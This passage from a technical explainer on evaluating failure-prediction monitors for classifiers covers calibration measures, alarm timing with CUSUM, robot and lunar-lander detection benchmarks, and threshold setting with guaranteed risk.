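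Some evaluators use bins with equal numbers of predictions. These separate the low scores, which equal-width bins lump together, but they don't change ECE here. With ten bins of 1,000, the 100 alarms share a bin with 900 predictions that score 0.02. The average score in that bin is 10.8%, the failure rate is 4.8%, and ECE is again 0.006. Bins of 100 would show the alarms as a separate point on the reliability diagram, but ECE would still be 0.006.

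Measuring the error only above the threshold is better. Among the 100 alarms, the average score is 0.90 and the failure rate is 0.30, a gap of 0.60. The failure rate among alarms is the monitor's precision, so the gap is the difference between the precision the scores imply and the actual precision.

Because there are few alarms, each bin also needs a confidence interval. For 30 failures among 100 alarms, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 40%, so chance can't explain the gap between the observed failure rate and a score of 0.9. For 3 failures among 10 alarms, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%, so a score of 0.5 could still be calibrated.

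### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures compare each score directly with the outcome and need no bins. Let eᵢ be 1 if prediction i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Then

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (sᵢ − eᵢ)²

log loss = −(1 / n) × Σ [eᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − eᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

Log loss and the Brier score are both better when lower. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that if a prediction has a 20% chance of being wrong, a score of 0.2 gives the lowest expected loss. They differ most in how heavily they penalize a failure that was scored as unlikely. In log loss, a failure with a score of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, and one with a score of zero makes the loss infinite. In the Brier score, the failure with a score of 0.001 adds just under 1, and no single prediction can add more than 1.

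The Brier score splits into three parts. If all predictions in a bin have the same score and π is the failure prevalence, then

Brier score = Σ (n_b / n)(s_b − e_b)² − Σ (n_b / n)(e_b − π)² + π(1 − π)

The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much the failure rates in the bins differ from the overall rate, and higher is better. The third depends only on how common failures are.

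For the 10,000 predictions with 100 overconfident alarms, the miscalibration is 0.0036, the resolution is 0.0008 and the third part is 0.0223, so the Brier score is 0.0251. A constant score equal to the prevalence of 2.28% would have a Brier score of 0.0223. The monitor does worse than this constant, even though its alarms are 13 times as likely to be failures as an average prediction. Changing the alarms' score from 0.9 to 0.3 removes the miscalibration and lowers the Brier score to 0.0215. The original Brier score alone does not show that the fault lies in the scale of the monitor's scores, which is easy to correct, rather than in their ability to separate failures from correct predictions.

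For the calibrated versions of Monitors A and B, the first part is zero, so any difference between their Brier scores comes from resolution.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Constant score of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0442 | 0.0475 |
| Log loss | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.199 |

Monitor A is far ahead on both, whereas Monitor B did better on AURC. Resolution squares the distance from the prevalence, so Monitor A's 300 certain failures raise it a lot. Monitor B's 5,700 certain successes add little, because their failure rate of zero is only five percentage points below the prevalence. They have more effect on log loss, by which Monitor B improves on the constant score by 22%, compared with 7% by the Brier score.

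Zhu and colleagues use a related split of proper scoring rules, in which grouping loss replaces resolution. Grouping loss arises when predictions with the same score have different true risks. If half of the predictions with a score of 0.1 are certain to be right and the other half have a 20% risk, the score is calibrated, but a better one would separate the two halves. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) starts from this difference in risk and proposes reordering predictions by their estimated risk after calibration.

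### Calibration methods that make failures harder to find

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so researchers have developed many methods to calibrate them. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that better-calibrated networks are often no better at flagging their own errors. Their 2024 paper, whose CIFAR-10 results appear in earlier sections, extends this work.

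They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each, and another network on ImageNet. One set of networks had ordinary training. The others used methods known to improve calibration:

- Mixup trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.
- Label smoothing replaces the certain label with one that leaves a little probability for every other class.
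- Focal loss gives less weight to training examples that the network already classifies confidently.

Two other methods penalised large raw outputs or differences between the probabilities for images of the same class. In every case, the failure score was the softmax baseline. The table gives the results for a ResNet110 network on CIFAR-10.

| Training | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Failures missed at 5% false alarms |
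|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76% | 9.94 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | 86.93% | 15.05 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 81.89% | 24.50 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | 90.70% | 10.70 | 45.9% |

On this network, mixup reduced ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%. Although mixup improved calibration, it lowered AUROC by almost four points and raised AURC by half. The ImageNet experiment showed a similar pattern.

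On all four types of network, mixup lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but at a 5% false-alarm rate (last column) it missed slightly fewer failures than ordinary training. Some of these differences are within the variation between runs, but there is no sign of harm at that threshold. Mixup probably does its damage among the errors the network makes with high confidence. A monitor limited to 5% false alarms would miss those errors anyway, but they matter in a system that keeps only its most confident predictions.

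Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods lower the network's confidence on all predictions, which brings the average down towards the accuracy. Correct predictions lose confidence too, so their scores overlap more with those of the errors. As evidence, they report that ECE fell over all predictions but rose among the correct ones. This rise confirms that correct predictions lost confidence, but it isn't evidence of miscalibration. Accuracy among correct predictions is 100% by definition, so their ECE is one minus their average confidence, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive ECE on its correct predictions if it ever makes errors.

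The harm also varies by method. In the extended study, focal loss cut the ECE of a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 from 8.00% to 1.35%, while its AUROC fell only from 86.20% to 86.07%. Calibration and ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined two techniques that steer training toward flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes barely affect the loss. For a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered ECE from 4.14% to 0.50% and raised AUROC from 90.76% to 93.76%.

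Xia and colleagues confirmed the result for label smoothing on larger tasks. They trained two types of network on ImageNet and one on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel, varying only the amount of smoothing. Smoothing slightly lowered selective risk at high coverage but raised it at low coverage, and the harm grew with the amount of smoothing. With a target of 1% errors on ImageNet, the smoothed networks could accept almost no predictions. In one street scene, the ordinary and the smoothed network both classified part of the pavement as road, but only the ordinary one assigned high uncertainty to the error.

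Xia and colleagues explain that label smoothing pushes down the network's largest raw output during training, and does so more strongly when the prediction is likely to be right. This narrows the gap between right and wrong predictions that a failure score relies on. Rescaling each input's raw outputs after training largely repaired the ranking. They also note that many of the accurate ImageNet networks that ranked their errors poorly in the comparison by Galil and colleagues had been trained with label smoothing. That would make the training recipe, which developers usually tune for accuracy alone, one likely cause of the poor rankings.

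### The dispute over temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common way to calibrate a network after training. It divides the network's raw outputs by one number, the temperature T, which the engineer fits on held-out data. It doesn't change which class the network predicts, and with two classes it can't change the order of the failure scores either.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature T can change which input looks more suspect. Suppose there are ten classes and T = 1. For one input, the top raw output is 1.5 above one rival and 20 above the other eight, which gives a top probability of 0.82. For a second input, it is 4 above all nine rivals, which gives 0.86. At T = 2, these probabilities fall to 0.68 and 0.45, so the second input becomes the more suspect. Its probability falls further because the higher temperature gives more weight to each of its nine rivals.

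Reports differ on whether this reordering helps. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC and selective prediction. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) also reports better AUROC, but found that temperature scaling sometimes made ECE worse. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered AUROC, by 0.9 to 1.8 points on three networks on CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-100. When they chose the temperature on the test set, which a real user could not do, AUROC rose by at most 0.24 points.

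The number of classes doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, because the networks and their training also differed. The temperature that makes the probabilities most accurate also need not be the one that ranks errors best. Rabanser and Papernot suggest that any benefit to the ranking is limited. On three types of network trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the excess AURC almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the excess AURC most, because it adds information about which inputs the networks disagree on. An evaluator therefore has to measure the ranking before and after calibration to know whether the method helps a monitor, because a lower ECE doesn't show whether the ranking improved.

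### Target calibration error

An operator may care less about the meaning of each score than about whether a system keeps to a promised error rate. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measure this with target calibration error (TCE). For a target risk α, they take the highest threshold at which the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones stays within α on a calibration set. They then apply this threshold to separate test questions and record the selective risk R(α) that results. TCE is the average gap over a range of targets, here from 5% to 30%:

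TCE = average of |R(α) − α|

If the target is 10% and 18% of the accepted answers are wrong, the gap is 0.08.

They tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general-knowledge and medical questions. One failure score was semantic entropy. To compute it, the model answers each question ten times, and the score is higher when the answers have more distinct meanings and are spread more evenly among them. Another was a correctness probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state before the model answers to estimate whether the answer will be right. A third combined the two. The table shows results for two of the models on TriviaQA, the general-knowledge set.

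| Model | Failure score | AUROC | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 4B | correctness probe | 0.752 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3 4B | semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3 4B | correctness probe | 0.888 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3 4B | both combined | 0.910 | 0.077 |

On Gemma, the two scores tie on AUROC, but semantic entropy misses its targets by almost three times as much. On Qwen, the scores with better AUROC have worse TCE. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so these gaps are uncertain. When Phillips and colleagues resampled the test questions, the standard deviation of TCE for semantic entropy on Gemma was 0.149. On Qwen, the standard deviations ranged from 0.009 to 0.032, about as large as the differences between the three scores.

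One cause of missed targets is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. If it does so in all ten attempts, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for a consistently right answer. On Qwen, many right and wrong answers tied at zero, but the probe gave them different scores. Adding the probe to an entropy score lowered TCE in most comparisons. One clear exception was Ministral 8B on the hardest medical set, where it raised the TCE of semantic entropy from 0.196 to 0.532.

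TCE measures how well a threshold chosen on one sample works on another, so it depends on the size of both samples as well as on the score. Despite its name, it doesn't test whether the score is calibrated as a probability. The procedure sets the threshold from observed error rates, so squaring every score would leave TCE unchanged. If the target risk is 10%, TCE is also the same for an actual risk of 5% as for one of 15%, although only the second exceeds the target.

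TCE also leaves out coverage. With the combined score, Gemma had similar AUROCs on TriviaQA (0.785) and the hardest medical set (0.789), but its TCE was 0.057 on TriviaQA and 0.657 on the medical set. Only 17% of Gemma's answers to those medical questions were correct, and the system withheld all of them at the permitted error rates. Selective risk is undefined when no answers are accepted, so Phillips and colleagues substituted the model's overall error rate of about 83%. The TCE of 0.657 is roughly that rate minus the average target. Without the coverage figure, a reader could mistake it for a severe breach of the promised error rate, even though the system gave no answers.

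## How soon a monitor raises the alarm

A monitor can rank predictions well, give calibrated scores and still raise its alarm too late. Timing matters when a classifier works on a stream, such as images from a car camera that takes 30 a second. One failure then usually spans many predictions, so the monitor has many chances to catch it, but also to raise a false alarm before it starts.

Five quantities describe the timing within an episode, which is one complete run of the system:

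- The onset, ν, is the step at which the failure begins.
- The alarm time, T, is the step of the first alarm.
- The detection delay is T − ν. An alarm before the onset is a false alarm.
- The lead time runs from the alarm to the harm that the failure would cause.
- The mean time between false alarms is the average number of steps until an alarm when nothing is wrong.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls the last of these the average run length. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate per step.

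Suppose a robot carrying a glass of water starts to tilt it at step 100 and would spill the water at step 130. An alarm at step 118 has a delay of 18 steps and a lead time of 12. The alarm is useful only if someone can still prevent the spill in those 12 steps.

### False alarms over a whole episode

If a monitor has a false-alarm rate of f at each check and the checks are independent, the chance that n checks all stay silent is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

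P(false alarm in the episode) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Successive checks are rarely independent, because one camera image looks much like the next. Whatever the dependence, the probability of at least one false alarm in an episode of n checks lies between f and nf (or 100%, if nf is larger). It equals f if every episode with a false alarm has one at every check, and nf if no episode has more than one. The table shows the range for a false-alarm rate of 5% per check.

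| Checks per episode | False alarms always coincide | Independent checks | False alarms never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

All three columns have an average of one false alarm per 20 checks. When the false alarms coincide, 5% of episodes contain 20 each and the rest contain none. Similar images tend to produce false alarms in clusters, so the share of a camera's episodes with at least one false alarm is probably lower than the figure for independent checks. An evaluator can only measure that share by running the monitor on complete episodes.

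A false-alarm rate of 5% per check is far too high for most streams. To keep false alarms to 5% of episodes, however the checks depend on one another, a monitor that makes 20 checks per episode needs a rate of 0.25% per check, and one that makes 500 needs 0.01%.

### CUSUM and the cost of fewer false alarms

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. This trade-off is best understood for CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a change in a stream, which Page introduced for industrial quality control in the 1950s. CUSUM adds up weaker evidence from many scores instead of waiting for one extreme score.

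Let p₀ be the distribution of the scores in normal operation and p₁ their distribution after the onset. After each new score xₙ, CUSUM updates a running total:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ) / p₀(xₙ))), starting from W₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold b. Scores more typical of a failure raise the total, and scores more typical of normal operation lower it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long normal period can't build up a large negative total that a later failure would have to cancel first.

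Suppose scores follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a failure raises the mean from 0 to 1. The logarithm then simplifies to xₙ − 0.5. Scores of 0.3, 1.4, −0.2, 1.9 and 1.2 give totals of 0, 0.9, 0.2, 1.6 and 2.3. With a threshold of 2, the alarm comes at the fifth score, although none of the scores is extreme.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the two results that link the threshold to false alarms and delay. The mean time to a false alarm is at least eᵇ steps, so a threshold of b = ln γ guarantees at least γ steps. The delay is then approximately

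delay ≈ ln γ / I

where I is the average amount that each score adds to the total after the onset. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p₁ and p₀, a measure of how different the two distributions are. For a shift of μ standard deviations, I is μ²/2.

With a shift of one standard deviation, each score adds 0.5 to the total on average. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the total has to reach ln 10,000 = 9.2, which takes about 18 steps. For one false alarm per 100 steps, it has to reach 4.6, which takes about 9 steps. The last column of the table shows the average wait if the monitor instead compares each score separately with a threshold that gives the same time between false alarms.

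| Steps between false alarms | CUSUM, shift of 0.5 | CUSUM, shift of 1 | Each score by itself, shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 steps | 9 steps | 11 steps |
| 1,000 | 55 steps | 14 steps | 55 steps |
| 10,000 | 74 steps | 18 steps | 306 steps |

Adding up the evidence helps a great deal when false alarms must be rare, but very little when they can be frequent. With CUSUM, each tenfold increase in the time between false alarms delays detection by the same number of steps, about 4.6 for a shift of one standard deviation. For the robot with the glass, accepting one false alarm per 100 steps instead of one per 10,000 would move the alarm from step 118 to step 109 and extend the lead time from 12 steps to 21. But about 63% of runs could then have a false alarm in the first 100 steps, compared with 1% at the lower rate.

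The delay depends more on the size of the shift than on the threshold, because halving the shift makes the delay four times as long. Xie and colleagues show a simulated stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 steps after the onset. CUSUM would have reacted faster with a threshold of 1, but it raised a false alarm at step 112. They point out that a delay of 60 samples lasts one second if a sensor takes 60 samples a second, and two months if it takes one a day.

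No other method can do much better than CUSUM when false alarms are very rare, because ln γ / I is also the theoretical lower limit on the delay as γ grows. The formula is approximate, but *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives a correction of a roughly constant number of steps, which matters less for long delays. Because the guarantee on false alarms is cautious, an engineer who finds the threshold by simulation can usually set it lower than ln γ and get a shorter delay.

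The delay also depends on when the failure begins. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that for a given mean time to false alarm, no method has the shortest expected delay for every onset. Lorden therefore measured the delay for the worst onset and the worst preceding data. By that measure, CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent scores with known distributions. In Halme and Koivunen's simulations, the worst onset was at the very start of monitoring, when the total is still zero. For many later onsets, other methods with the same mean time to false alarm were faster than CUSUM.

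These results assume that the engineer knows how the scores will change, which is rarely true of a classifier's failures. An engineer who expects a shift of 1 would have CUSUM subtract 0.5 from each score. If the failure shifts the scores by only 0.4, the total tends to fall even after the onset. Dependence between scores also undermines the guarantee on false alarms. CUSUM can also miss a failure that lasts only five steps, because it relies on the change persisting.

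The average delay may be the wrong thing to minimise. If harm compounds, as in a failing power grid, a delay of 18 steps can be much more than twice as bad as one of 9. Halme and Koivunen describe Poor's penalty, which grows exponentially with the delay. If each step adds 10% more harm than the one before, the penalty is about 51 for 18 steps and 16 for 9. They also describe a criterion that penalises early alarms by how early they are, which suits replacing a machine part shortly before it would fail.

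### Monitors A and B on a stream

Monitors A and B behave very differently on a stream. Suppose that every prediction the classifier makes is right before the onset and wrong afterwards, and that each failure score is drawn independently from the monitor's scores for predictions of that kind.

If Monitor A's threshold is set just below the scores of the 60% of wrong predictions that it detects, it raises no false alarms and catches the failure by the second wrong prediction in 84% of episodes.

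Monitor B's top group contains every wrong prediction but also 40% of the correct ones, so one score from that group is weak evidence of an error. For Monitor B, CUSUM amounts to counting consecutive scores from the top group. If the alarm is set to go off at ten in a row, there is a false alarm about once in 15,900 correct predictions, and every failure is caught by the tenth wrong prediction. An alarm based on single scores, with the same false-alarm rate, would need about 6,400 wrong predictions on average to catch a failure. A failure predictor that performs very poorly on single predictions at low false-alarm rates can therefore work well on a stream, provided that failures last and the scores are close to independent.

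### A benchmark on a simulated lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* measures ranking and delay on the same data. A trained program lands a simulated spacecraft, and a "failure" is an abnormal condition, such as a faulty sensor or a stuck engine, rather than a wrong prediction. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the abnormal condition begins at step 166. Eight detectors learned normal behavior from 30 clean runs and then scored 20 runs for each of nine abnormal conditions.

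AUROC compares abnormal runs with clean ones at the same steps. The delay is the number of steps from the onset to the first score above the detector's threshold. If no score exceeds the threshold, the delay is counted as 334 steps, the rest of the run. For five of the conditions, the table compares the detector with the highest AUROC to the one with the shortest delay.

| Abnormal condition | Highest AUROC: delay (AUROC) | Shortest delay: delay (AUROC) |
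|---|---|---|
| Engine repeats an old command | 45 (0.919) | 32 (0.889) |
| Spacecraft's movements become exaggerated | 297 (0.927) | 27 (0.899) |
| Movements become exaggerated gradually | 326 (0.869) | 81 (0.799) |
| Sensor readings arrive late | 323 (0.697) | 73 (0.533) |
| Movements change only when the main engine fires | 334 (0.636) | 146 (0.470) |

For the late sensor readings, PEDM had the best AUROC but averaged 323 steps, while the fastest detector averaged 73. PEDM predicts the spacecraft's next state and scores the error. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal data, and abnormal scores rarely exceeded that. Its average is so close to the limit of 334 steps that it could come from one alarm after 110 steps and 19 runs with no alarm. In the last row, PEDM's average equals the limit, so it never raised an alarm before the end of a run.

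PEDM also had the best mean AUROC over all nine conditions (0.874) and the longest mean delay (272 steps). Its long delays are due more to its threshold than to its scores, because most of the other detectors set their thresholds at a high percentile of the clean scores and PEDM did not. A fair comparison of delay would give all the detectors the same false-alarm rate per run.

The fastest detector for late readings, which summarises recent readings with simple statistics, may not have detected anything, because its AUROC of 0.533 is barely better than chance. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 1.35% of steps would also have an average delay of about 72 steps. The delay ignores alarms before the onset, so a monitor that sounds continuously from the first step has a delay of zero. Choosing the fastest of eight detectors after the experiment therefore favours those that raise many false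 alarms.

The result for exaggerated movements is better evidence of speed, because the same simple statistics reached an AUROC of 0.899, close to PEDM's 0.927, and raised the alarm 270 steps earlier. Even here, a reader needs to know how often the detector would have raised an alarm by the same step of a clean run. Some scores rise as a run goes on, which can cause alarms even when nothing is wrong. One of the eight detectors could distinguish the late part of a clean run from the early part with an AUROC of 0.812.

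### Missed failures and uncertain onsets

Averaging delay over only the detected failures can favour a monitor that misses the hard ones. Suppose the 40% of wrong predictions that Monitor A cannot recognise all belong to the same episodes instead of being scattered. With no false alarms allowed, Monitor A catches 60% of failures immediately and never catches the rest, so its average delay is zero. Monitor B catches every failure but looks worse because it takes up to nine steps to do so.

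*OOD-RL-Bench* removes this advantage by counting a missed failure as the longest possible delay. But the average delay then depends on the length of the episodes. If a monitor catches half of the failures immediately and misses the rest, its average delay is 50 steps when 100 steps remain after the onset and 500 steps when 1,000 remain. The share of failures caught within a fixed number of steps doesn't have this problem, and the lead time the system needs can determine that number.

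Outside a simulation, it may also be unclear when the failure began. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* notes that an early mistake in a robot's understanding or plan can lie dormant until the robot touches an object much later. If a robot identifies the wrong cup at step 20 and grasps it at step 80, an alarm at step 90 has a delay of 70 steps measured from the misidentification, or 10 measured from the grasp.

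Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, marked the onset of failure by hand in simulations of robots controlled by three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They went through 500 runs per model frame by frame and marked the first clear deviation from the task, such as missing an object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered and completed the task, they also marked the recovery. In a failed run, every moment after the first deviation counts as failure. If a robot drops a cup, picks it up again and later fails for another reason, the onset is therefore the drop. The same drop and recovery would count as a brief deviation in a successful run.

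For many earlier detectors, researchers avoided this work by labelling every moment of a failed run as failure, including the normal movements at the start. Such labels can hide how badly a detector judges individual moments. For one robot model on unfamiliar tasks, the detector ActProbe was slightly better than another detector, SAFE-MLP, at separating failed runs from successful ones (AUROC of 69.5% against 67.7%), but much worse at separating failing moments from normal ones (55.4% against 76.6%).

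### Scores that combine accuracy and time

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, reject onset labels because they are laborious to mark and the point of failure is arbitrary when a robot can retry. They instead time the alarm from the start of a run, as a share of the run's length, and combine this with precision in a score called AUCPDT, the area under the penalized detection time curve.

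For a given threshold, the penalized detection time of a failed run is the time of its first alarm, measured from 0 at the start of the run to just under 1 at the end. A failed run without an alarm counts as 1. The evaluator averages this time over all failed runs and calculates precision, which here is the share of runs that fail among those with an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run has a detection time of 0, but its precision is only the share of all runs that fail.

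The evaluator repeats this for every threshold and discards any threshold if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. With the remaining thresholds in order of increasing precision,

AUCPDT = Σ (precisionₖ − precisionₖ₋₁) × detection timeₖ

AUCPDT sums detection time over precision, starting from the share of runs that fail, and lower is better. Suppose four of ten runs fail. With a strict threshold, the monitor raises one alarm, 20% of the way through a failed run. Its precision is 100%, and its detection time is (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.8, since each missed failure counts as 1. With a looser threshold, it raises alarms in three failed runs, at 10%, 40% and 50% of their length, and in one successful run. Its precision falls to 75% and its detection time to 0.5. An alarm at the start of every run gives a precision of 40% and a detection time of 0. AUCPDT is therefore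 (0.75 − 0.40) × 0.5 + (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 0.375.

AUCPDT can reverse a ranking of detectors based only on precision and detection rate. Seligmann and colleagues compared six detectors on a set of simulated tasks in which robots handle objects. STAC, which measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree, had the highest area under the precision-recall curve (1.00) but the worst AUCPDT (0.31). ACE, which measures how much the planned actions vary, had the lowest area (0.89) but tied for the best AUCPDT (0.12). STAC separated failed runs from successful ones almost perfectly but took longer to do so. In one of their experiments with real robots, smoothing a score more strongly over time also made detection more accurate but tended to delay it.

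A single AUCPDT value does not distinguish late alarms from missed failures, because a miss counts as a detection time of 1. At a given threshold, a monitor that catches every failure halfway through the run has a detection time of 0.5, and so does one that catches half of the failures at the first step and misses the rest. Seligmann and colleagues justify this scoring by assuming that the system can recognise a failure automatically when the run ends. That is reasonable for a robot that runs out of time while stacking blocks, but not for one that spills hot water during the run.

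AUCPDT measures time from the start of the run instead of from the failure, so it also rewards alarms that come before anything has gone wrong. A score that identifies difficult tasks from the first image could do very well without detecting any failure as it happens. AUCPDT also measures time as a share of the run's length, which isn't a reaction time, since 10% is one second of a ten-second run and twelve seconds of a two-minute one.

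The highest (worst) possible AUCPDT is one minus the share of runs that fail. If 80% of runs fail, a useless detector scores at most 0.2, but if 20% fail, 0.2 is a good score. Values from tasks with different failure rates are therefore not comparable. If all runs have the same length, random alarms don't raise precision above the share of runs that fail, so they don't improve the score. But failed runs often last longer, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Suppose half of the runs fail, and successful runs last 100 steps while failed ones last 300. Random alarms on 1% of steps occur in 63% of the successful runs and 95% of the failed ones, so precision rises from 50% to 60% although the alarms carry no information.

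Plotting accuracy against alarm time keeps the two quantities separate. Ma and colleagues do this for 15 thresholds and draw a line at the average onset. At the most accurate threshold, their detector's average alarm came before that line, which they interpret as timely warning. But the average alarm time can match the average onset even if every alarm is badly timed. For example, two failures might begin 30% and 70% of the way through their runs, with alarms at 70% and 30%. Both averages are 50%, but the first alarm is late and the second is false. Calculating the delay for each run would reveal both errors, and Ma and colleagues' onset labels make this possible.

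## Setting a threshold from limited data and holding it in use

Comparing monitors at a 5% false-alarm rate requires setting each monitor's threshold to produce that rate, which is easy on a test set with known labels. For a monitor in service, the engineer must set the threshold before the new predictions arrive, using other labelled predictions called calibration data. The false-alarm rate in service can differ considerably from the intended 5%.

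### Why the test curve is optimistic

Suppose a test set contains 100 correct predictions, and an evaluator sets the threshold at the sixth-highest of their scores, so that five of the predictions raise alarms. The ROC curve shows a false-alarm rate of 5% at this threshold, but the rate on new data from the same source is 6/101 on average, or 5.9%, because the evaluator fitted the threshold to these 100 scores. The rate on new data is above 5% for about 62% of such test sets, and above 10% for about one in twenty.

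The performance estimate becomes even more optimistic if the evaluator tries many thresholds or monitors on the same data and keeps the best, because the best result is probably due partly to luck. A fair test therefore needs separate calibration and test data. The engineer chooses the threshold on the calibration data, and the evaluator applies it unchanged to the test data and reports the resulting detection and false-alarm rates.

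*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) points out that a threshold that just meets a target on held-out data can still miss it on new data, because the held-out sample is finite. The engineer therefore has to leave a margin, whose size depends on the number of calibration cases.

### How many cases a limit needs

Suppose an engineer has m correct predictions, drawn independently from the same source as future ones. The most cautious threshold that still uses the data is the highest of their m scores, with an alarm only for scores above it. If α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, this threshold is too low only if none of the m scores lies in the top share α of the distribution. Each score avoids that top share with probability 1 − α, so

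P(true false-alarm rate > α) = (1 − α)ᵐ

Tied scores can only make this probability smaller. If the engineer accepts a probability δ of being wrong, (1 − α)ᵐ must be at most δ, which gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, this is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the engineer needs 59 correct predictions.

| False-alarm limit | Correct predictions needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
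| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number is roughly 3 / α. More data allows a lower threshold. For a 5% limit, one calibration score may lie above the threshold with at least 93 cases, and two with at least 124.

Limiting false alarms in this way does not limit misses. If the threshold for each of Monitors A and B is the highest score it gives to any of 59 correct predictions, both have 95% assurance of a false-alarm rate under 5%, and both average 1.7%. But Monitor A detects about 61% of failures, while Monitor B detects about 4%.

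The same calculation applies to misses, with failures in place of correct predictions. If a monitor with a fixed threshold catches all of 38 failures, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/38) = 7.6%. Supporting a 5% limit again takes 59 failures, all of them caught. Failures are also much harder to collect than correct predictions. If 5% of predictions are failures, an engineer has to label about 1,180 predictions to find 59 failures, and if 0.1% are, about 59,000.

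### Selection with guaranteed risk

Selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, takes more work to certify, because the number of accepted predictions changes with the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed an algorithm for this, called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target risk and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding the bound. The algorithm then works as follows:

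1. Sort the m labelled calibration predictions by confidence.
2. Accept the more confident half, and count the accepted predictions n and the errors k among them.
3. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors among n predictions would have a probability of only δ′. This b is an upper bound on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below the target, accept more predictions. Otherwise accept fewer. Each round halves the range that is left to search.
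5. Stop after log₂ m rounds, rounded up, and return the last threshold with its bound.

The bound in step 3 solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′, summed over j = 0, …, k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j predictions from n. Each round is another chance for a bound to be wrong, so δ′ is δ divided by the number of rounds.

Take 1,000 calibration predictions, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05. There are ten rounds, so δ′ is 0.005. The first three might go like this:

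| Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.8% | accept more |
| 750 | 20 | 2.7% | 4.6% | accept more |
| 875 | 35 | 4.0% | 6.0% | accept fewer |

In the third round, the observed error rate is under the target, but 35 errors in 875 predictions could easily come from a true rate above 5%.

The method assumes that the calibration predictions and future predictions are independent draws from the same distribution, but it makes no assumption about the quality of the confidence score. A poor score lowers coverage and may leave no threshold that meets the target, so the user has to check the returned bound against the target. The guarantee applies only to the error rate among accepted predictions, not to coverage or to any particular group of inputs.

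Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on half of each dataset's standard validation images and tested on the other half, with δ = 0.001. In all 38 settings they report, the error rate on the test half stayed below the target. On CIFAR-100, a 10% target gave 9.4% errors at 60% coverage. On ImageNet, a 2% target gave 1.9% errors at 59% coverage when an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five.

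Their published bounds nevertheless look too low for the stated confidence. At the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the monitor accepted about 3,911 calibration images, of which 31 were errors. With δ = 0.001 and 13 rounds, the binomial formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, while their table lists 0.99%. A 1% bound would allow only about 17 errors. The test results are still good evidence that the thresholds worked on those images, but not that the chance of exceeding the target was one in a thousand.

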